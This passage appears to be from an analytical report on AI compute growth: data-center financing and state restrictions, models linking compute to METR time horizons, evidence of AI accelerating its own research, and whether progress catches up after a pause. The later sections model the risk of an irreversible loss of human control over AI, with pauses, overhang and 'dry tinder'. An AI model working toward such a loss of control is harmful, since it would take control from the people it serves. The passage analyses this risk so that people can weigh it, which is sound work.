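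The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implies a 68% chance of default within five years. That is not a forecast, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk and the contracts trade so rarely that a few trades can move the price. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at only 28%.

The spread on a bond is the extra interest it pays over a safe investment. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* shows that spreads rose unevenly in the three months to early December.

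| Borrower | Typical increase in spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chip makers | 0.30 |
| Data-center projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 5.57 |

The increase is almost nothing for the four strongest hyperscalers. An extra 0.15 percentage points on the $279 billion of bonds that hyperscalers issued in 2026 would add about $420 million a year in interest, or roughly 0.05% of their capex.

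Even CoreWeave doesn't have to borrow at 18% to build its next data center. It plans to avoid unsecured borrowing at these rates through 2027 and expects to pay 7% to 7.5% on loans secured by its chips, which would cover more than 90% of the related spending. If it borrowed the last tenth at 17.5%, the average rate would still be about 8.3%. But secured lenders get paid first if a company fails, so each new secured loan makes the older unsecured bonds riskier.

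Even so, CoreWeave has little room for higher costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it paid $846 million in net interest but had an operating income of only $207 million. In the first nine months of the year it spent $23.6 billion on capital expenditure, while its operations generated $5.6 billion in cash. If lenders stopped financing the company, it would have to slow construction quickly.

Credit can recover within months. In November 2025, the builder Applied Digital paid about 10% to borrow for a data center that CoreWeave would rent, and by the following June it paid 7% (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). The rate fell without any change in the law, but a recovery after 2026 might also depend on lenders knowing what rules Texas and other states will adopt.

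### Construction and orders kept growing

Industrial, utility and mining companies lost about $4.2 trillion of market value between June and late November, as investors became less confident in the data-center boom. Yet an analyst in Okaz said that construction had not slowed and order books were at record levels. US spending on data-center buildings, excluding chips and computers, reached $96 billion in the twelve months to September.

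Most of this evidence comes from before the elections. Amazon and Alphabet repeated their spending plans in October, and their next regular updates are due in early 2027. Microsoft's $5 billion cut followed construction delays, not a decision to build less.

In the last week of November, the server makers Dell and HPE both raised their forecasts for the year, Dell for the third time. Their shares still fell, HPE's by 16.3% in a day. Investors may have been worried about 2028, but customers were evidently still buying servers three weeks after the elections.

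A few early signs point the other way. On the morning after the elections, OpenAI's leaders discussed whether they would have to lower their expectations for 2027 data-center capacity. In Chicago, delayed power lines pushed one data center's opening into 2028, and S&P Global Ratings downgraded its bonds as a result. Approval delays could lead to downgrades for other borrowers, even if no state passes a ban.

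### Lost, delayed or moved

Dan Ives estimates that the US will lose at least 10% of its 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centers, and he thinks up to 20% could face much longer approval times. The venture capitalist Brad Gerstner estimated that 25% to 35% of the US build-out planned for 2027 is at risk. That looks high, because most new capacity that year will come from projects that already have approval, though "at risk" could mean only delayed.

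Brett Ryan of Deutsche Bank expects companies to find somewhere to build the capacity they want, and Powell McCormick said every hyperscaler was considering sites outside the US. Ryan's view is compatible with Ives's estimate of what one country will lose, because Ryan is talking about what companies will eventually build in any country.

Suppose companies plan to open 100 gigawatts of data centers worldwide, 60 of them in the US, and restrictions stop 10% of the US share. The worldwide total falls to 94 gigawatts. If companies replace four of the six lost gigawatts abroad two years later, the lasting loss is only 2% of the worldwide plan, though the US has lost 10% of its planned capacity. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much capacity would move abroad.

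The effect on compute could be even smaller. Chips and memory are scarce, and companies can ship them to whichever site is ready. A canceled building in Ohio reduces the world's compute only if the chips meant for it can't be used elsewhere. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy thinks shortages of equipment such as chips should worry developers in Texas more than a ban on new permits. Lists of planned sites also include many that would have failed anyway.

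A company that loses a site, though, must find land and electricity elsewhere, and may have to wait a year or two for a new building. The new export-license rule for five Asian countries exempts US-owned companies, but lenders have become wary of data centers there. Hyperscalers already operate in many countries and can borrow cheaply, so they can move more easily than a neocloud whose lenders financed one site.

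Baron Fung, an analyst at Dell'Oro Group, expects companies to move some projects and pay more of the energy costs themselves, while construction as a whole continues. A state with stricter rules might then lose data centers to a state with looser ones, and total US compute would barely change. Moving projects would be harder if Texas, Georgia and Ohio all tightened their rules at once.

Ryan's view also assumes strong demand. During a boom, a company that loses a site has good reason to look for another. During a slump, it may prefer to keep the money, which Luria expects would improve its cash flow. If investors come to doubt the returns on AI while states are restricting construction, more of the blocked sites will be permanently lost, and lifting the restrictions later won't bring them back unless demand has also recovered.

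## What does slower compute growth do to AI capabilities?

In the simplest model of AI progress, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI capabilities. Measurements from 2026 don't fit that model well, because capability growth seems to have sped up without a matching rise in compute growth. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems caused this by helping to build their successors. If they did, slower compute growth might delay progress by less than the model predicts.

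The usual measure of capability in this debate is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A model that completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours has a 50% time horizon of two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it succeeds that often only on easier tasks. The AI evaluator METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially in those years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects what would happen to the horizon if compute growth slowed.

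### From compute to time horizon

Their model starts with training. Let *C* be the compute that a developer uses to train a model and *A* its algorithmic efficiency. If researchers find a method that gets the same result from half the compute, *A* doubles. The time horizon, *Y*, depends on the two multiplied together:

*Y* ∝ (*A* × *C*)^*g*

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that *g* is about 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same. The formula also implies that

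growth of *Y* = *g* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

These are continuous growth rates, so quadrupling every year is twice as fast as doubling every year.

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which need compute of their own, *E*. The model assumes that

growth of *A* ∝ *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If *E* stayed fixed, *A* would keep rising and its growth would fade. For *A* to grow steadily, *E* must grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, and the growth of *A* then settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth of *E*. If training and experiments receive compute that grows at the same rate, the two steps combine into one:

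growth of *Y* = *g* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

Everything before the last term is constant, so growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts *λ*/*β* at about 0.95, which makes the constant about 0.89. With that constant, the horizon doubles in just under seven months if compute quadruples every year, close to what METR observed. The table starts from a seven-month doubling time and applies the proportional rule to slower compute growth.

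| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 4x | 7 months |
| 2.5x | about 11 months |
| 2x | 14 months |
| 1.3x | about 37 months |

Growth of 1.3x is roughly what flat spending would eventually allow if chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year.

### Evidence for the model

To test the link between training compute and time horizon, you need models that differ in compute but share algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues used two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained models of several sizes in nearly the same way. They inferred most time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

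This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted a single slope to all 30, letting each combination of family and benchmark start at its own level. Training compute then explained about 91% of the remaining variation in the horizon (an R² of 0.906, on logarithmic scales). The largest models fell a little below the line, possibly because Llama's developer, Meta, used the same training text for every size, so some sizes used compute less efficiently than others. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

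Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, since it comes from only two families. The fit also tests only half of the model. It supports a steady link between training compute and the horizon, but doesn't show whether better algorithms depend on more compute for experiments. That is also hard to determine from historical data, because AI companies' staff, budgets and compute all grew together.

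Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. OpenAI's staff had been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, growth in the horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth completely would eventually reduce the horizon's growth rate to about a tenth of its old value.

Some algorithmic progress needs very little compute, however. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. But methods that speed up a tiny model may fail on a large one, and researchers need a lot of compute to find out.

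### Projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's September 2025 projections of its own spending, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The slowdown would delay 80% reliability on one-month tasks by seven years.

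A slowdown delays harder milestones longer because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose the horizon's doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 14 in 2028. A milestone three doublings away at that point would take 42 months instead of 21, a delay of 21 months. A milestone six doublings away would take 84 months instead of 42, a delay of 42 months.

Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further. When Whitfill and colleagues let *g* fall as compute rises, the model fits their data slightly better, and the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

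The surprises of 2026 made the spending path out of date, but most forecasters still expect slower growth from 2028, so the path's shape may be more useful than its dates. Whitfill and colleagues also published a web tool that converts any compute path into a time horizon forecast.

### What the 2026 measurements show

The time horizon has recently grown much faster than the trend the model is based on. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI systems on a revised set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the results, reports recent growth of tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

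Compute would have to grow about 11-fold a year for the model to explain the fall in doubling time from seven months to four, but OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold a year through 2025. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that the faster pace will probably end once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but they can't do so indefinitely. On this view, much of the acceleration was a one-time gain, and later progress will depend more on total compute.

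The newest measurements are also very uncertain. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Understanding AI notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to estimate its limit precisely.

A doubling of the horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the model's assumption that *g* is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer it from the steady growth of the horizon, but some of that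 growth may have come from a range of tasks where difficulty barely rises with length.

METR's tasks also favor work that a computer can check. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers capabilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR found continued exponential gains on some tasks but weaker results where success depends on judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

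Results from inside AI companies are lower still. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long. This is partly because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster.

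OpenAI's data still show rapid improvement. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

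In November 2026, after 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data, METR reported that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main public evidence. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It credited about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

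Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Critics have offered other explanations for the rise in scores. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Anthropic's Mythos model got a one-time boost from a much bigger training run, and that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast after accounting for it. Todd had raised a similar possibility in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and doubted that such increases could continue. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have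 been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) describes another objection, that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

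METR and these critics could both be right. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but AI agents and experiments also run on chips. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, though the agents cost OpenAI less than the list price. If AI labor is speeding up research, a chip shortage would limit how much of that labor a developer can use.

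OpenAI's researchers also seem to regard compute as scarce. In a survey, they were willing to give up a smaller share of their team's compute than of its staff to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers, given to separate questions, were 30% of compute and 40% of staff.

thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no sign that compute, data or a lack of algorithmic ideas would stop progress within 12 months. METR was not confident in this. The finding presumably assumes that Anthropic's compute keeps growing, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if compute growth slowed.

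A rough calculation using the version of the model with researchers suggests that, with a fixed stock of chips, progress would still slow down even if AI systems did all the research labor. The calculation assumes that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of this labor. More labor speeds up progress, but ideas also get harder to find, which slows it. Progress accelerates only if *a* × *λ*/*β* is greater than 1, where *a* is the weight of labor, as opposed to compute, in research. The estimates for OpenAI are 0.67 for *a* and 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, which gives a product of 0.64.

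How quickly it would slow depends on how fast algorithms were improving beforehand. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that they improve 3.5-fold a year, but the confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Epoch AI estimates about 3-fold a year for pretraining alone. The table starts from 3.5-fold a year and, for illustration, sets *β* to 1.

| Algorithmic efficiency (starting at 1) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
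|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 3.5 | 12 | 43 |
| Compute fixed, AI does the research labor | 2.8 | 5.9 | 11 |
| Compute fixed, research labor fixed | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

If training compute also stayed fixed, the time horizon would roughly double in three years with fixed labor and roughly triple with AI labor. On the old trend, it would grow about 35-fold in that time.

These estimates are too uncertain to rule out self-accelerating research. If labor were the only input, the product would be 0.95, and a small error could put it above 1. AI systems might also become better at choosing experiments, which would let them learn more from the same chips. But they have shown little of this ability in the NanoGPT speedrun. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run improving an already highly tuned version, and the best two made it only about 1% and 1.5% faster.

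### A training cap, a construction halt and a funding squeeze

The proportional rule assumes that all of a developer's research compute slows together. Actual slowdowns would affect training, experiments and paid service differently.

| Slowdown | Algorithm research | Existing chips | Paid service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Continues with more compute each year | Available for everything except larger runs | Can keep growing |
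| Halt to construction | Continues, but competes for a limited stock of chips | Run until they wear out | Competes with research for chips |
| Funding squeeze | Developers may cut it early, because it brings in no immediate revenue | Run as long as customers cover the running costs | Continues where it makes money |

A training cap stops the growth of *C* but lets *E* keep growing. With *λ*/*β* at 0.95, algorithms supply almost half of the growth in the horizon, so the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to about 14. Halving the growth of all research compute would have the same effect, although the cap limits only final training runs, which use about a tenth of that compute.

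A cap might slow progress by even less than that. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, write that AI made large gains in mathematics and science that year mostly without larger training runs, as developers instead used reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning. The cap's effect would therefore depend largely on whether it counted reinforcement learning as part of the run. But some better algorithms are most useful in very large runs, and a cap would prevent developers from getting their full benefit.

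**Construction halt.** A halt would have little effect until the leading developers could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. Their compute for training and experiments would then stop growing, and algorithms would improve at roughly the slower rates in the efficiency table. More efficient models would ease the competition for chips because developers could serve the same customers with fewer chips. Developers could also keep hiring researchers, which would be harder in a funding squeeze.

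A funding squeeze could reduce a developer's research compute even while its total compute was still growing. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, using 60 for research and 40 for customers. A year later it can afford only 120 units, and customers need 70. That leaves 50 for research, 17% less than before. Because the developer needs the revenue, it can't easily take chips back from its customers.

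AI labs inside Google or Meta would be least affected by a funding shortage, because those companies have profits from other businesses. Progress at the frontier could therefore slow much less than one would expect from the industry's average spending.

### Why better algorithms may not replace compute

If algorithms become three times as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute. This is why many commentators expected spending on chips to fall after the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models.

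Epoch AI argued that spending was more likely to rise. Better algorithms make a large training run more rewarding because the same number of chips produces a more capable model. Epoch AI calls this the performance effect. As AI gets cheaper and better, customers also use it in place of other things, such as human labor, which Epoch AI calls the substitution effect.

As with Level 3's bandwidth, total spending rises only if usage grows more than enough to offset the lower price. So far spending on AI has risen, with investment in AI compute growing more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. Better algorithms clearly did not prevent the increase, though this doesn't prove that they caused it.

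As computing became cheaper, US spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. It declined after the dot-com crash and had fallen to about 0.6% by the time Epoch AI wrote. Epoch AI suggests that customers had most of the computers they wanted, and thinks the AI market could reach the same point if AI remains a tool for routine tasks. If AI can replace workers across the economy, its market is far larger, since about 60% of US GDP goes to labor.

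Better algorithms could prolong a funding shortage that began because customers had all the AI they wanted, since developers could serve those customers with fewer chips. But if a law limited compute while demand was still strong, better algorithms would make each additional chip more valuable to the companies that the law prevented from getting it.

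## Does AI progress catch up after a pause ends?

AI progress would probably make up part of the time lost to a pause if companies kept adding chips and improving algorithms during the pause. Otherwise, it would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs and found no clear case of full catch-up, but it is hard to tell how many of those technologies ever went through a comparable pause.

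### The overhang argument

Suppose the whole world banned progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban completely. Chip makers would keep improving their products during the ban, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Capabilities would then rise very fast, or even jump, until they closed this overhang and returned to the pre-ban trend.

A jump like this could be more dangerous than steady progress. Safety researchers would have spent five years studying old systems and would have little time with each new one. The public would also have less time to adjust to each level of capability before the next arrived. If every pause ended this way, it might be safer not to pause.

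The argument depends on somebody suddenly lifting or evading the restriction, and on developers being able to catch up. AI Impacts' earlier post *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, describes two simple models, in which progress either returns to its old rate or jumps back up to an underlying curve of possible progress. Stein-Perlman expects something between the two.

A developer that pauses alone will soon regain any lead it lost if it can jump to where it would have been without the pause, but not if it resumes at its old rate. Anyone who expects a large jump after a pause should therefore also expect a lone pause to do little lasting harm to a developer's position.

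Growth can also be faster after a pause without ever reaching the old trend. A developer that lost a year might progress at twice its usual speed for six months and then return to its usual speed. The faster progress would be enough to worry safety researchers, but the developer would still be six months behind the old trend.

Cheaper chips alone would produce only a small overhang. If AI chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the same money buys about 3.7 times as much compute after five years. Without a pause, a developer whose compute quadrupled every year would have about 1,000 times its starting compute after the same period. Most of that thousandfold growth comes from higher spending, so a large overhang requires companies to keep buying chips throughout the pause.

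### The search for precedents

AI Impacts took its graphs from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on the cost and production of different technologies over time, and from its own 21 case studies of sudden technological progress. It looked for graphs that showed a clear trend, then a pause, then growth fast enough to return to the trend. When it found one, it checked whether something outside the technology, such as a law or a war, had caused the pause, and whether better inputs had driven the recovery.

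The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War had shifted industry to military work, and the record hardly improved until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for two years. It did not quite get back to the trend line of the 1920s and 1930s before progress stopped again.

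This case resembles an AI pause in its cause, and progress did catch up afterwards, but only partly and briefly. Fast cars also attracted little money, with even the most expensive record-breaking vehicles costing only millions or tens of millions of dollars. AI Impacts suggests that somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more. AI developers have far more money and would probably use better chips as soon as the law allowed.

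The graph for fiber-optic cable looks the most like an overhang, because performance stalled and then climbed all the way back to the old trend. It stalled because the next generation of cable needed three important design changes at once, while most generations had needed only one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Neither case shows what happens when a law stops a technology that could otherwise have advanced.

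AI Impacts also considered bans that governments later reversed. The US prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while US industrial methods improved and foreign producers stayed in business. AI Impacts could not find comparable cost data from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, but the Great Depression had also left them with less to spend.

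Nuclear power presents a different problem, because the trend before the slowdown may be a poor benchmark for recovery. US reactors became cheaper in the 1960s and then much more expensive as safety rules tightened. Advocates of looser rules hope that costs could fall tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. According to AI Impacts, a full return to the old trend would instead make reactors a million times cheaper than today's. That trend is based on only four years of data, from 1963 to 1966, and AI Impacts doubts that it would have continued for long even without new rules.

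An AI developer has caught up after a pause if it reaches the level it would have reached without one. That level may be well below a straight extension of the old trend, because compute could not have quadrupled every year forever, and most forecasters expect spending to grow more slowly from 2028 even without a pause.

### Why catch-up may be rare

AI Impacts suggests several reasons for the lack of examples of progress catching up after a pause. One is that governments rarely lift a ban completely (the "regulatory ratchet"), and developers can't fully catch up while part of it remains. Rules on recombinant DNA, for instance, are still stricter than they were before the 1974 moratorium.

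A ban can also drive away investors and skilled staff. Investors fund an unproven technology because they expect it to succeed, and even a ban meant to be temporary gives them reason to doubt that. Venture capital may return quickly after the ban ends, but skilled staff take longer to replace because some have changed careers and students have chosen other fields.

This probably applies less to AI in 2026 than to a technology that only start-ups are developing. The hyperscalers have other profitable businesses, and a ban on new models might not affect the revenue that many AI products already earn.

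Perhaps the most important reason AI progress might not catch up after a pause is that a pause reduces demand for AI's inputs, such as chips. Jet engine makers lost nothing when people stopped building record-breaking cars, but AI is a major market for graphics chips like Nvidia's and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips. If a pause made companies buy fewer of these chips, manufacturers would have less money and less reason to improve the next generation.

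AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban than catch up. It still considers an overhang plausible and worth worrying about.

### Objections to the search

Of the several hundred graphs, only those with a pause imposed from outside can test the argument. Many of the series had pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but AI Impacts does not say how many of those pauses had an outside cause. One commenter argued that pauses with an outside cause are extremely rare. If only five technologies had gone through one, for example, a single partial recovery would be one case in five, and the absence of a full recovery would prove little.

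Another commenter proposed warships as a better precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 sharply limited battleship construction until its limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Aircraft and aircraft carriers improved in the meantime. By the commenter's count, the US Navy had seven fleet carriers and one small escort carrier when it entered the Second World War, and it built 27 more fleet carriers during the war. If each escort carrier counts as 0.3 of a fleet carrier, the Navy's carrier force grew more than eightfold by 1945.

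AI Impacts found that figures for total naval tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian navy, but not for those of the other great powers. It did not trust this result, because the figures contained obvious errors and no available data set seemed accurate to within a factor of two. The war is also a better explanation than the treaty, because a country fighting Japan would have built many ships whether or not it had limited its fleet in the 1920s.

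The carriers are therefore weak evidence that a pause causes a surge, though they suggest that the event that ends a pause can cause one. If a government abandoned an AI pause because it feared war or a rival's progress, it might spend far more on AI than before. Progress would then be faster than the old trend even if the pause had created no overhang.

A commenter also disputed the nuclear example, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors, most of which companies never built. On this view, if strict rules ended, the industry would grow slowly while it rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, then faster once it could use those designs.

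### How much time can growing compute win back?

There is no precedent to rely on, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how a developer could recover lost time. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, that the developer's compute doubles every six months, and that half of it goes to capabilities research.

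In Gan's numerical example, capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 according to

growth of *F* = *φ*(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

Here *K* is the developer's total compute and *x* is the share it uses for capability research. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. The factor *φ*(*F*) represents the help researchers get from their own models. By the end of the period, this help makes research ten times as fast as at the start with the same compute.

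Now suppose the developer begins a year late. Its compute has quadrupled, so one eighth of it equals half of what the developer had a year earlier. The developer can use that eighth to retrace its original path exactly, reaching every milestone 12 months late. This is a return to rate, and it leaves seven eighths of the compute for customers and safety research. A developer that started two years late could do the same with about 3% of its compute.

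If the developer again puts half of its compute into capability research, it goes faster than it would have without the pause. For a 12-month pause at the start, Gan's equations reduce to

2^(*t*′/12) = 2^(*t*/12) + 1

where *t* is the month in which a milestone would have arrived at full speed, and *t*′ is the month in which it arrives after the pause.

| Original date of the milestone | Date after a 12-month pause | Delay |
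|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Month 6 | Month 15.3 | 9.3 months |
| Month 12 | Month 19.0 | 7.0 months |
| Month 18 | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |

The developer recovers almost seven of its 12 lost months, since it needs only about 11 months for work that would originally have taken 18. Over a longer period, the delay would keep shrinking but never quite reach zero. The result falls between Stein-Perlman's two models, as he expected.

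This depends on the strong assumption, which Gan acknowledges, that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. AI Impacts' point about demand is a reason to doubt it. The next table uses the same equation but varies how much compute the developer has when the 12-month pause ends. In each case, compute then goes back to quadrupling every year.

| Compute at the end of the pause | Time needed after the pause | Final delay |
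|---|---|---|
| Four times the starting amount | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Twice the starting amount | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |
| Same as at the start | 18.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Half the starting amount | 22.1 months | 16.1 months |

The developer finishes a year late if compute stays flat during the pause, and loses more time than the pause took if compute shrinks. These numbers are illustrative, but compute growth during a pause can determine whether the delay shrinks or lengthens afterwards.

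Compute growth during a pause could also change how rivals behave. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. After both had kept to an agreed pause for 24 months, the follower would need only 5.7 months, presumably because it would have far more compute by then. The leader would therefore have less than half as much time to respond if the follower broke the agreement.

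### Is a fast recovery more dangerous?

Gan also estimates how a pause would affect the chance of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He separates the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in use, which grows every month, from the danger of moving to a more capable one. He measures both as cumulative hazard. A total hazard of *H* implies a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a hazard of 1.386 means a 75% chance.

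Suppose nobody learns anything about safety during a 12-month pause at the start. The pause itself adds only 0.0282 to the total hazard because the model in use is still fairly weak. Afterwards, the developer has more compute and moves through the more dangerous levels of capability faster, taking about a quarter less time per level near the end of the period. This reduces the hazard by 0.201. The net reduction is 0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%.

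The same pause would be less useful later, when the developer would have to spend the year with a more dangerous model. If the pause starts at month 12.8 of the original 18, it adds as much risk as it removes. If it starts after that, it raises the risk unless researchers use the time to make AI safer.

In this calculation, the pause is safer because catch-up is fast. Gan assumes that the danger of advancing rises in proportion to speed. A developer that gains the same capability in half the time therefore runs twice the monthly risk for half as many months. The total risk from advancing stays the same, but the developer spends less time with dangerous models.

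People worry about overhang because they expect faster progress to be more dangerous. A developer in a hurry might skip tests, misread warning signs or train a model far more capable than it expected. If monthly danger rose with the square of speed, doubling the speed would double the total danger of gaining a given capability. With this change to Gan's example, and the risk at full speed kept at 75%, the early pause raises the probability of catastrophe to about 78% instead of lowering it. The pause would make no difference to the risk if monthly danger rose with speed to the power of about 1.6.

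Nobody has measured that power, or any other part of the risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says his results are implications of those judgments, not estimates. Surveys of AI researchers have found far lower median risks, of 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the same early pause would lower it to about 8.8%. The break-even month would not change, because the added and saved hazards would shrink by the same proportion.

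The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more worried about a fast recovery. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire. In one, hardware and algorithms keep improving while AI development stops, and an "explosive" advance follows when the pause ends. People would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous models, and governments can no longer control them. Bostrom presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

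One reader objected that a pause has already failed if chips and algorithms keep improving, because a proper pause would stop both. That is a reasonable goal for a treaty, but a government would have to restrict chip makers and researchers as well as the companies that train large models.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes unused compute as "dry tinder" that could bring very fast progress once an international agreement collapsed. It rates this risk as lower for a US-only pause, which could last only about a year, the time it estimates China would need to catch up. An agreement that included China could last for years or decades, so far more compute could accumulate.

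*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, a proposed deal between the US and China that would hold AI progress to roughly its historical pace and delay superintelligence until around 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if the countries had never made a deal.

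How much this matters depends on how high the risk would have been without a deal. If catastrophe was 99% likely anyway, a faster race could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have kept AI from rapidly improving itself, a decade of accumulated chips could remove that limit and create a new danger.

Algorithms could build up in the same way. Under Plan A, companies would publish their new methods, and a joint body would decide which were too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once. Each year, more companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to join a race.

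### Training bans, construction bans and market busts

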